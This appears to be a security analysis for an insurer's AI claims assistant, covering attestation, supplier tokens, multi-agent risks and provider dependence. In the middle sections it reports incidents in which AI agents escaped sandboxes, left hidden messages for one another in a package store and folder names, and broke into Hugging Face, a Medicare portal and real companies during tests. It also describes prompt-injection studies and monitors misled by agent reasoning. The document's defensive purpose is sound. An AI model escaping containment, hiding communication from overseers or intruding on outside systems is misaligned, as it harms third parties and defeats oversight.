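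*Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker, requests attestations from providers and records what they return. In one set of results, a Venice model had no attestation available, and requests for others timed out. Since changes in March and April 2026, NEAR AI's gateway has verified each protected machine before using it, but the tracker describes the gap there as "narrowed, not closed". According to the tracker, a passing result also doesn't guarantee end-to-end privacy. The insurer should run the check in its own software and not send a letter when an attestation is missing.

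NVIDIA explains that attestation typically happens once, when a machine starts, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. That check shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether someone later exploited a bug in it. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for standard Intel and NVIDIA hardware, reduces checking time to a few milliseconds per request by reusing recent attestations, though the evidence gets older the longer a customer reuses it.

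### What an attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code, or the model, is harmless. If the measured program contains a line that copies every prompt to a log, the attestation will still be valid. Someone has to read the code and notice the line, and a complete serving system is far longer than 851 lines. If the attestation also covers the model's weights, it confirms that the provider loaded a particular file, but it doesn't show how that model will respond to a repair estimate with hidden instructions.

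A protected machine also doesn't guarantee that the service around it keeps secrets safe. In the autumn of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, and Miller writes that one was apparently Phala, which runs only protected inference. Miller doesn't establish where the secrets leaked. They could have leaked before reaching the protected machine or after leaving it, or the protection itself could have failed.

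An attacker may also be able to divert the connection to the protected machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into this attack led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The customer's software verifies a genuine machine but then encrypts the data for a different one that the attacker has compromised. The researchers tested seven ways to tie an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. AEGIS also ties its attestation to a TLS certificate, so an operator should check whether the same attack works on it.

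Physical access is a deeper problem, because the provider or its hosting company owns the building where the servers stand. In TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, academic researchers attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems, including keys used to sign attestations. Someone with such a signing key can forge an attestation that an ordinary machine is protected, and a customer's software would accept it and send the letter.

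The NVIDIA benchmarking study lists people with physical access among those confidential computing keeps out. That claim is too strong in light of TEE.fail. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from those AEGIS can withstand. Confidential inference still makes theft much harder for a remote intruder, or for an employee who can log in to a server but can't physically open it. It offers much less protection against a provider or data-centre owner willing to tamper with its own machines. The insurer should therefore ask who owns the building and who can reach the servers, and keep removing details the model doesn't need from the letters.

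## How do connected agents and services carry harm across organisations?

An attested gateway can protect a doctor's letter on its way to the model, but the claims assistant also exchanges data with other companies. It uses a connector to send queries to the document-search company and reads whatever comes back. Someone who breaks into that company can therefore harm the insurer through a connection the insurer set up on purpose. AI agents can also harm outside organisations. In 2026, agents under test at several large developers broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

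### What crosses each link

Suppose the insurer expands its assistant. The search company now indexes old claims directly from the insurer's online document store. The insurer also works with a repair network, a company that manages a group of garages and runs its own agent to book repairs.

When the assistant uses its connector, it sends data out in each query and receives text in each result. The model reads that text, including any instructions someone has hidden in it. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

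To index the document store, the search company needs permission to read it. An employee of the insurer logs in to the store and clicks a button to grant it, and the store issues the search company a delegated token. From then on, the search company's servers contact the store directly, bypassing the insurer's egress proxy. Someone who steals the token doesn't need the employee's password, because the login has already happened.

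When the assistant asks the repair network's agent to book a garage, instructions cross the boundary by design. The second agent then acts on them with its own permissions, so anyone who can alter the message can use those permissions without having been granted them.

| Link | Data | Instructions | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector to the search company | Queries go out, old claims come back | Text hidden in results or in the tool's description | Whatever the connector's login permits |
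| Token held by the search company | Everything the token covers | None needed | Access until the token expires or someone revokes it |
| Request to the repair network's agent | Details of the claim | The task, and anything an attacker adds to it | Use of the other agent's permissions |

### Tools that change after approval

If the insurer installs a tool on its own machines, it can read the code, pin the version and check the hash, so the tool stays the same until the insurer updates it. A remote tool runs on another company's computers, where its owner or an intruder can replace the code at any time. As Anthropic warns, the insurer's original decision to trust the tool may then no longer apply.

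The tool's description can change too. An agent usually receives the description from the tool's server, and the model reads it to decide when and how to use the tool. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that a deceptive description can influence which tool a model picks and what it sends. The insurer could store a hash of each approved description and stop using a tool when its description changes. This wouldn't catch a tool that keeps its description but starts saving a copy of every query.

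Pinning also has limits, because it fixes the code but not the material the code fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a project's introductory page containing malicious instructions. A local tool that forwards queries to an outside service is only partly pinned, since the service can still change.

Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory after it lists them. It advises operators to treat any others as untrusted and to test them first on fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. The insurer could run a new search tool on 200 invented claims. A good result would show only how the tool behaved that day, so the insurer would have to repeat the test periodically.

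### When the request comes from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared how 18 models from mid-2025 responded to the same malicious instructions from different sources. Each model ran an agent that could execute commands on a computer, and the researchers tried to make the agent install malware.

| Source of the instructions | Models that ran the malware at least once |
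|---|---|
| A user typed them | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| The agent found them in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent passed them on | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The last test used two agents. The first could look up documents but couldn't run commands. It read a poisoned document and passed the command it contained to the second agent, which ran it without further persuasion. The user still got a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong.

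The percentages count a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once in up to 18 attempts, with six versions of the instructions each tried up to three times. The 100% therefore means that every model failed at least once, not that the attack always works. The difference between documents and fellow agents comes from only three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one asked, so some of its compliance came from its role.

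However, that role is common in real systems. Chu observes that agents lower in a hierarchy usually follow the coordinating agent's instructions without checking them independently. Because the work is split, the suspicious document goes to an agent that has no dangerous tool, while the agent that has the tool sees only a request from another agent.

Newer models resist injection much better, but we won't know how they treat one another until someone repeats the experiment with them. Claude Opus 5 passed browser tests, but those tests measured resistance to attacks through web pages, which a model has more reason to distrust than messages from a fellow agent.

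Anthropic describes how developers can make this worse. A separate agent that reads untrusted documents can protect the main agent, as long as it returns only structured facts, such as the price, date and garage number from a repair estimate. But if it returns a written summary, and the main agent trusts that summary more than the original because it came from "us", the main agent will also put more trust in any fraudster's instruction the summary repeats.

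People can also be misled about which agent sent a message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which each agent states its own name and role in its messages. If a compromised agent calls itself a security auditor, the screen shows its message with the auditor's styling and a trust badge. A claims handler might take apparent agreement between two agents as confirmation, even though one of them could have written both messages.

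Malicious text can also spread from agent to agent. Chu cites an experiment in which a single doctored image, given to one agent, compromised more than a million others. The agents passed the attack on in their ordinary messages, so the attacker didn't need access to the channels between them. Malicious text saved in an agent's memory can return every time the agent starts.

Anthropic nearly ran into this problem. After the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out credentials, staff posted the malicious prompt in Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

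### One supplier's tokens, many customers' systems

An attacker who steals tokens doesn't need to deceive any agent. Salesloft Drift is a sales tool that uses AI agents to research potential customers. Companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to enter those companies' Salesforce accounts.

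Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, a law firm's notice to clients, explains that the attackers exported customer records and searched them for passwords and API keys that might open other systems. On 26 August the attack seemed to affect only Salesforce connections. Two days later Mandiant, Google Cloud's security company, reported that attackers had also abused Drift's tokens for Google Workspace, which companies use for email and documents. The safest assumption was now that every Drift connection might be compromised.

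A customer with strong passwords and a perfect sandbox would have been just as exposed, because the attackers used access the customer had already granted to Drift. The insurer's token at the search company creates the same risk. If the search company has 500 customers, an intruder there can find 500 tokens in one place.

The platforms stopped the attack by revoking tokens. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked every active Drift token, and Google revoked the affected ones and switched off Drift's connection to Workspace. This protected customers who hadn't yet heard of the problem, but it also stopped Drift from working for them. Passwords and keys the attackers had already found in the records stayed valid until each customer changed them.

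### Twelve suppliers and one bad year

An insurer could easily have a dozen suppliers with access like this. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others. The chance that all 12 get through a year without a breach is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%, which leaves a 21.5% chance of at least one breach. Over five years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%.

Real suppliers often rely on the same cloud companies, login services and software libraries, so their risks aren't independent. Suppose half of each supplier's risk comes from one cloud company that all 12 use. The cloud company has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a breach would expose every supplier at once. The other half is still separate for each supplier.

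| Where the 2% risk comes from | Chance of at least one breached supplier in a year | Chance of six or more | Average number breached per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier separately | 21.5% | About 1 in 19 million | 0.24 |
| Half from a shared cloud company | 12.4% | 1% | 0.24 |
| All from a shared cloud company | 2% | 2% | 0.24 |

The average number of breaches is the same in every row, and the insurer is more likely to have a year without any when its suppliers share their risk. But a shared breach affects all the suppliers at once. The insurer would have to replace 12 sets of tokens on the same day, with no unaffected supplier to turn to. If the suppliers' risks were independent, it could plan to replace one company's tokens in an afternoon and use another supplier in the meantime.

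The insurer can't take the 2% from a supplier's own record alone, because a supplier with excellent security can still lose data through a company it depends on. The Fireworks break-ins reached Uber, Notion and Cursor within the same few weeks. The insurer should therefore ask each supplier which outside companies hold its credentials or its customers' data. If eight of the 12 name the same company, the insurer should plan for losing all eight at once.

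### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. To keep them off the public internet, OpenAI let them install software packages only through an internal package store, which it ran using a program called Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the sandboxes shared one credential for the store. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. The agents could use the store as a message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential already let them save files there.

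| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a scan of the research network, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and investigators find that someone has taken administrator control of it |
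| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 9 July | An agent uses another unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert points OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
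| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two investigations and tells Hugging Face |

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They found users' credentials already exposed on the internet and used them along with flaws in the platform to get further into it. They ran code on 41 of its production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

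On 9 July, OpenAI's ordinary network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through the package store, which OpenAI had allowed because the tests needed it. Anthropic had learned from the Cowork leak that allowing an address opens every function behind it to attack, and the same was true of the package store on OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a model helped sort its security alerts, and that several alerts together revealed the attack. Staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2,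 an open-weight model. An insurer that expects to use its usual provider's models to investigate an attack should check beforehand whether the provider would allow it.

OpenAI had several warnings before July, but different people saw different parts. When the incident response leaders repaired the store, they didn't know that agents were using it to communicate. When tests resumed, agents found a new way to leave messages, by hiding them in folder names.

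These agents were also far more dangerous than a claims assistant. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

The shared message board is more relevant to ordinary operators, because many give their agents a shared folder or chat channel. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who imagines personal agents linked by email, Slack and shared documents instead of a package store. Green calls this "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is malware that copies itself from one system to the next.

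### Security tests that reached real companies

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The tests, built by an outside company, Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text.

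According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so models could reach the internet without breaking out of containment.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to extend its attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

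The models mostly used simple weaknesses, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July. By the time of its report it had reached two organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. An insurer could suffer the same kind of accidental intrusion without having any connection to the company running the test.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July it had mostly blamed the test setup and said that Claude believed the targets were simulated, but it now concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly.

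When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An operator that gives an agent an attack exercise therefore shouldn't count on the agent to notice an open connection and stop.

Two other developers had similar accidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's model internet access. The model, from the Muse Spark series, then exploited a security flaw at another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites a source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems.

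Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May, during another test by Irregular. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) and Willison also link Irregular to an incident at OpenAI. That link can't explain the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. The connection is clear for Anthropic, Meta and Google. The three competitors had hired the same specialist, much as the 12 suppliers depend on one cloud company, so they made the same kind of mistake within months of each other.

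An agent can take unauthorised actions even when there is no error in the network settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of such actions. When an agent needs the internet, the operator has to limit which sites it can reach and what it can do there.

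### Twelve weeks before Medicare's operator heard

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government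 systems may also have been compromised, and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

The delay could matter even when the intruder took little. If an organisation keeps its access logs for 60 days, it will have deleted the records for 18 June by the middle of August. When the warning arrives in September, the organisation can't check what the agent opened and has to rely on the developer's account. An insurer that wants to investigate late warnings should keep its access logs for at least six months. The logs can leave out the contents of claims, which would limit the damage if a thief copied the logs.

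### Limiting what each link can carry

Researchers have proposed many more safeguards for agents than they have tested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 (42%) of those matches had been tested directly. Even among those, strong protection was uncommon. The incidents are therefore a useful guide to what each safeguard might have changed.

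If each agent has its own credential, the operator can tell which agent did something and revoke its access without stopping the others. OpenAI's shared credential made this difficult, and OpenAI removed it from new work after the crash in July. Each Claude Cowork session gets a token with limited powers, which an administrator can revoke separately from the user's. The insurer could have its software issue a new token for each of its 400 daily claims. Other systems must also be able to verify an agent's identity cryptographically, since any agent can type a name into a message.

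Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should act under its own identity or inherit its user's permissions. For the claims desk, giving the assistant its own identity seems better, because a claims handler may be able to release payments and read every file, and the assistant doesn't need to do either.

An early expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, just as it does for a stolen provider key. But an intruder who is still inside the supplier's systems can often get new tokens, because the supplier usually also holds a longer-lived credential for requesting them. Narrow permissions still help in that case. If the search company's token covers repair claims but not medical files, an intruder there can't use it to read a doctor's letter.

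A read-only connector can't delete a claim or change a bank account number. Anthropic notes that operators can use an agent far more widely if it can read a database but not write to it. However, a data thief only needs to read, as Cursor's loss at Fireworks showed, and a read-only connector still lets instructions in and data out.

The insurer should treat messages from the repair network's agent as untrusted. It can require each reply to consist of a date, a price and a garage number from an approved list, and check each one with ordinary code. A comments field would again let instructions reach the model, so any comments should bypass it and go to a claims handler.

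A second model can check the messages, but what it reads can mislead it. Anthropic tested monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning misled them into treating its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. The insurer should give any monitoring model a record of the agent's actions, such as the addresses it contacted, along with the agent's explanation.

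**The insurer needs a fast way to disconnect a supplier.** The Drift case shows that revoking tokens can quickly stop a theft in progress, but the insurer has to know which tokens exist. It should keep a list of every connection, what each one can reach and who can revoke it, and practise disconnecting a supplier on a quiet day. The claims desk also has to be able to work without that supplier for a while. Handlers can search old claims by hand, though more slowly, if the insurer still has its own copy of the files.

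Disconnecting an account may not remove everything an intruder left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to create new administrator credentials, which the store accepted. After a breach, the insurer therefore has to replace both its tokens and the keys its systems use to create them. It also has to look for accounts the intruder added and remove any malicious text from shared folders, chat channels and agents' memories before it reconnects anything.

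## What do contracts, backup providers and self-hosted models change?

The insurer can disconnect a supplier that causes trouble, but the supplier can also end its service or change it without asking. Anthropic warns operators that a remote tool may change after they approve it, and a remote model can change in the same way.

### What a provider can change or withdraw

Providers regularly replace old models with new ones. An operator can often request a dated version of a model, instead of a name that always leads to the newest one, so that an upgrade doesn't suddenly change the insurer's drafts. The provider will eventually retire that version, though, and using it doesn't protect against faults in the machines and software that run it.

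Anthropic had such faults in August and early September 2025, when three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The model names stayed the same, and customers complained before Anthropic had found the causes. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If a claim takes five requests, each with an independent 16% chance of being misdirected, 58% of claims (1 − 0.84^5) would include at least one misdirected request. But customers who reached a wrong server tended to be sent there again, so the misdirected requests were concentrated among fewer customers. The insurer could notice such a change early by running the same 50 invented claims every morning and comparing the drafts.

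Outages are easier to notice. On 10 June 2025, many requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed over more than ten hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine update that disconnected GPU servers from its network. The outage lasted longer than a working day at the claims desk, so handlers might have had to process 400 claims by hand.

Governments can also force a provider to withdraw a model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. American customers therefore lost access too. A European insurer that relied on either model could not have prevented this with any contract or sandbox.

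Eligibility rules can change as well. Since 12 November 2026, access to Claude has depended on a user's location and a company's ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic excludes businesses in unsupported regions, such as China, and companies elsewhere with controlling owners in those regions. The insurer could therefore lose access if it, or perhaps its gateway company, were bought by such an owner.

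Individuals have also reported losing accounts. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users say Anthropic blocked them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. These reports are the users' own and concern the chatbot, but an insurer should still avoid running its claims desk on one employee's account.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

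The US Department of Defense objected to the control that Anthropic kept over Claude. In the autumn of 2025, it told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

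Hegseth's formal decision on 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under a 2018 law on technology purchases. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. By two votes to one, the judges held that this doesn't require a bad motive. They gave three reasons for the Pentagon's concern:

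- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users on more than one occasion.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation that was under way.

The judges also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In their view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

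Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could expose other technology companies to similar treatment over ordinary licence terms.

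The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but according to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The court also noted that the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official still negotiating with Anthropic wrote, "I think we are very close here".

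The government's remaining argument was about trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that didn't trust the company could simply stop buying from it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, and the September ruling remained in force.

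The two courts emphasised different kinds of influence. A provider shapes a model during training, and that influence remains wherever the model runs. If the model runs on the provider's own machines, the provider can also change it or switch it off later. The California evidence counters the concern about a remote switch-off, but a trained model from any company may still refuse a task. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Before using a model on real claims, an insurer should test whether it will read a doctor's letter about an assault or an overdose.

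The dispute also affected organisations that had no part in it. Some agencies blocked Claude immediately. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The insurer should list its own dependencies while its providers are still available.

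### What a contract can prevent

A contract can require a provider to delete data, report breaches or give notice before it retires a model, but the Pentagon case shows that a contract alone may do little. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit", because the company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Similarly, a customer can't technically enforce a provider's promise to delete the customer's letters, or see whether the provider does so. Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping chats from Notion's customers, but thieves still found copies there.

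The claims assistant raises a further difficulty because the insurer's contract is with the gateway company, which has its own contract with the provider. The insurer has to make sure the gateway company gets the same promises from the provider, which may otherwise owe the insurer nothing directly.

| Contract term | What it can do before or during an incident | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
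| Zero data retention | Leaves less for a thief to copy, if the supplier complies | A claim for breach of contract |
| Approval of new subcontractors | Lets the insurer object before another company receives data | A record of who held the data |
| Audit rights | May reveal a bad setting before a thief finds it | Evidence about who was at fault |
| Notice of a breach within 24 hours | Gives the insurer time to revoke keys that still work | Data already copied stays with the thief |
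| Notice and help when the service ends | Gives the insurer time to move | Little help if a government orders an immediate stop |
| Compensation | May encourage the supplier to take more care | Money, usually up to a limit |

Fast notice is probably the most useful of these terms for limiting a breach. Fireworks told Uber about its breach three days after discovering it, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the operator of Australia's Medicare portal. EU data-protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach "without undue delay". A contract can set a deadline in hours, which the law doesn't.

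Compensation is often worth less than it appears, and it cannot make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. Suppose the insurer pays its provider €60,000 a year, and the contract limits compensation to one year's fees. A breach that exposed 30 days of claims would affect about 12,000 people, so the limit would be €5 per person.

Some operators must by law include such terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must state where the supplier processes data, set conditions for using subcontractors, and require the supplier to help when an incident occurs. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and provide a transition period when the service ends.

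DORA also requires a firm to plan how it would leave such a supplier and to consider whether it relies too much on one company. These duties can prevent harm because the firm has to prepare before anything fails. However, the firm remains fully responsible to its regulator. The insurer must first decide whether its claims assistant supports a critical or important function. It may not if the desk could work by hand for a week, but it probably does if handlers have forgotten how.

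Six national cyber agencies have also published joint guidance on agentic AI. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and give agents narrow permissions. These steps are meant to prevent harm, but the guidance isn't law and provides no compensation if harm occurs. An insurer that follows it by not letting the assistant release payments benefits even if the provider breaks its promises.

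### A second provider

Suppose a claims desk's provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a second provider has the same record and the two fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours).

As with breaches, a backup provider protects the insurer less if both providers rely on the same cloud company. If that company causes half of each provider's downtime, the insurer will still lose about 22 hours a year, so it should ask where each provider runs its models. Sending requests to both providers through one gateway also weakens the protection, so the backup should have its own route. After a big outage, many other customers may switch to the same backup at once, so the insurer should check that its account there allows 2,000 requests a day.

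Prompts written for one model may work badly on another. The backup model may choose different tools or make more mistakes reading a repair estimate, so the insurer has to test it regularly. The insurer can test with invented claims so that the backup provider receives no real letters until an emergency.

Once the insurer does send real letters, another company can read them and may keep copies. If each provider has a 2% yearly risk of a breach, adding a second, independent provider nearly doubles the chance of at least one. The expected loss depends on how much data each provider holds. A breach would expose little data at a backup that handles five days of claims a year and then deletes them. If the insurer divides its daily work equally between the two providers, both will hold recent letters all year.

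A second American provider would help as a backup if the first had a technical fault, but a broader version of the June order could make both unavailable. A provider under another government would reduce this risk, though it might be subject to other orders.

### A model in the operator's own cloud account

An operator can also use a model through the cloud company that already hosts its other systems. With a managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the operator connects through its own account and the cloud company runs the model. Alternatively, the operator can rent machines from the cloud company and run a downloadable model on them, which lets it control the software and the machines' network rules.

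A managed service can remove a company from the route. If the insurer already keeps its old claims with the cloud company that runs the service, connecting directly to the model there adds no new company that can read them, and the insurer no longer needs its outside gateway. The cloud company could still read a letter while the model processes it, unless the service uses confidential inference.

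Such an arrangement may also limit what the model's developer can do. In the Pentagon's deployment, Anthropic only supplied the model and couldn't see the prompts. The model didn't change after deployment. To update it, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies tested before anyone could use it. This was a special service for national security customers, so the insurer shouldn't assume an ordinary cloud account has the same limits. It should ask who can see prompts, who decides when the model changes, and whether the old version stays available while its replacement is tested.

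Government staff lost access to Claude even with this degree of separation, because the president ordered its use to stop. A private connection likewise doesn't help an insurer if its regulator forbids the model or the cloud company closes the insurer's account.

### An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines

The insurer can keep its letters away from model providers by downloading an open-weight model and running it in its own building. NVIDIA's OpenShell supports this. The company's *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026) explains that the program inside the sandbox sends its model requests to a local address, inference.local, and a router passes them to a model that the operator runs. The operator then removes every outside model provider from the allowlist.

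This closes the route to the provider, but not the route to the document-search company, which the assistant still needs. The arrangement also depends on the router's settings. If an engineer points it to an outside server during an outage and forgets to change it back, the program will still use the local address, but the router will send the letters to the outside server. The insurer should also block outside model providers in a separate firewall.

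A provider can't take away a self-hosted model by changing its terms, and the model's weights stay the same until the insurer replaces them. The software that runs the model can still introduce faults, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The model also keeps the behavior its developer trained into it, including refusals.

The insurer gives up the strongest closed models, since their developers don't offer them for download. This may matter little for reading repair estimates and more for weighing conflicting medical evidence. Hugging Face analysed its own break-in with an open-weight model, so such models can do demanding work. But the insurer can't assume that an open-weight model resists prompt injection as well as the closed model it replaces. If it followed a fraudster's instructions more often, the payment checks would have to catch more fraud, even though every letter stayed private.

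Self-hosting also costs money. Suppose two suitable servers, one of them a spare, cost €6,000 a month each, and part of an engineer's time costs another €4,000. At 12,000 claims a month, that comes to €1.33 per claim. If the number of claims falls by half, the cost per claim doubles, whereas a provider that charges by the token would charge less in total. The engineer has to install security fixes, replace failed parts and test new models.

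Many organisations neglect this work. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses where a program can reach an AI service) exposed on the internet in a September 2026 count. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check on web requests, though some of the rest may have had other protection. The count leaves out systems on private networks, so it can't show what share of all self-hosted systems is exposed. Still, it shows that running a model in-house doesn't guarantee privacy. A stranger who finds an open model server can use it at the owner's expense, and may be able to read stored prompts if the server keeps them.

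The insurer should put its model server on an internal network, require a key even there, and try to reach it from outside after every change. A company that can't keep up this work would probably protect its letters better by using a competent provider.

### Choosing for the claims desk

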